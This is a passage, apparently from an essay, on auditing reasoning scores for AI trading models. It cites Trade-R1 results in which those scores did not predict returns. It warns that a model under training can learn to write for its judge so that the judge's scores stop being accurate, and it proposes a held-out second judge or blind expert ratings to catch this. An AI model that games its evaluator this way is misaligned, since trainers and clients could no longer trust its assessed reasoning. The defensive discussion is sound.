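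The results of *Trade-R1* don't pass even an informal version of this audit. On Chinese shares, the models with reasoning scores of 0.437 and 0.974 earned nearly the same return. On US shares, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest reasoning score of the seven models tested, 0.471, and the highest return, 21.3%. Four months is far too short to conclude that the score is worthless. Accurate reasoning also helps a client in other ways, such as by showing her when a recommendation is based on a guess.

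The trainer also has to repeat the audit after training, because a judge's scores may be accurate for the untrained model's answers but become unreliable once the model learns to write for that judge. Using a second judge that was kept out of training, or asking human experts to rate a sample without knowing the results, can reveal this sooner than returns can.

Results are least useful for auditing checks that guard against rare losses, because a few calm years can make rejecting a crash-prone fund look like a mistake.
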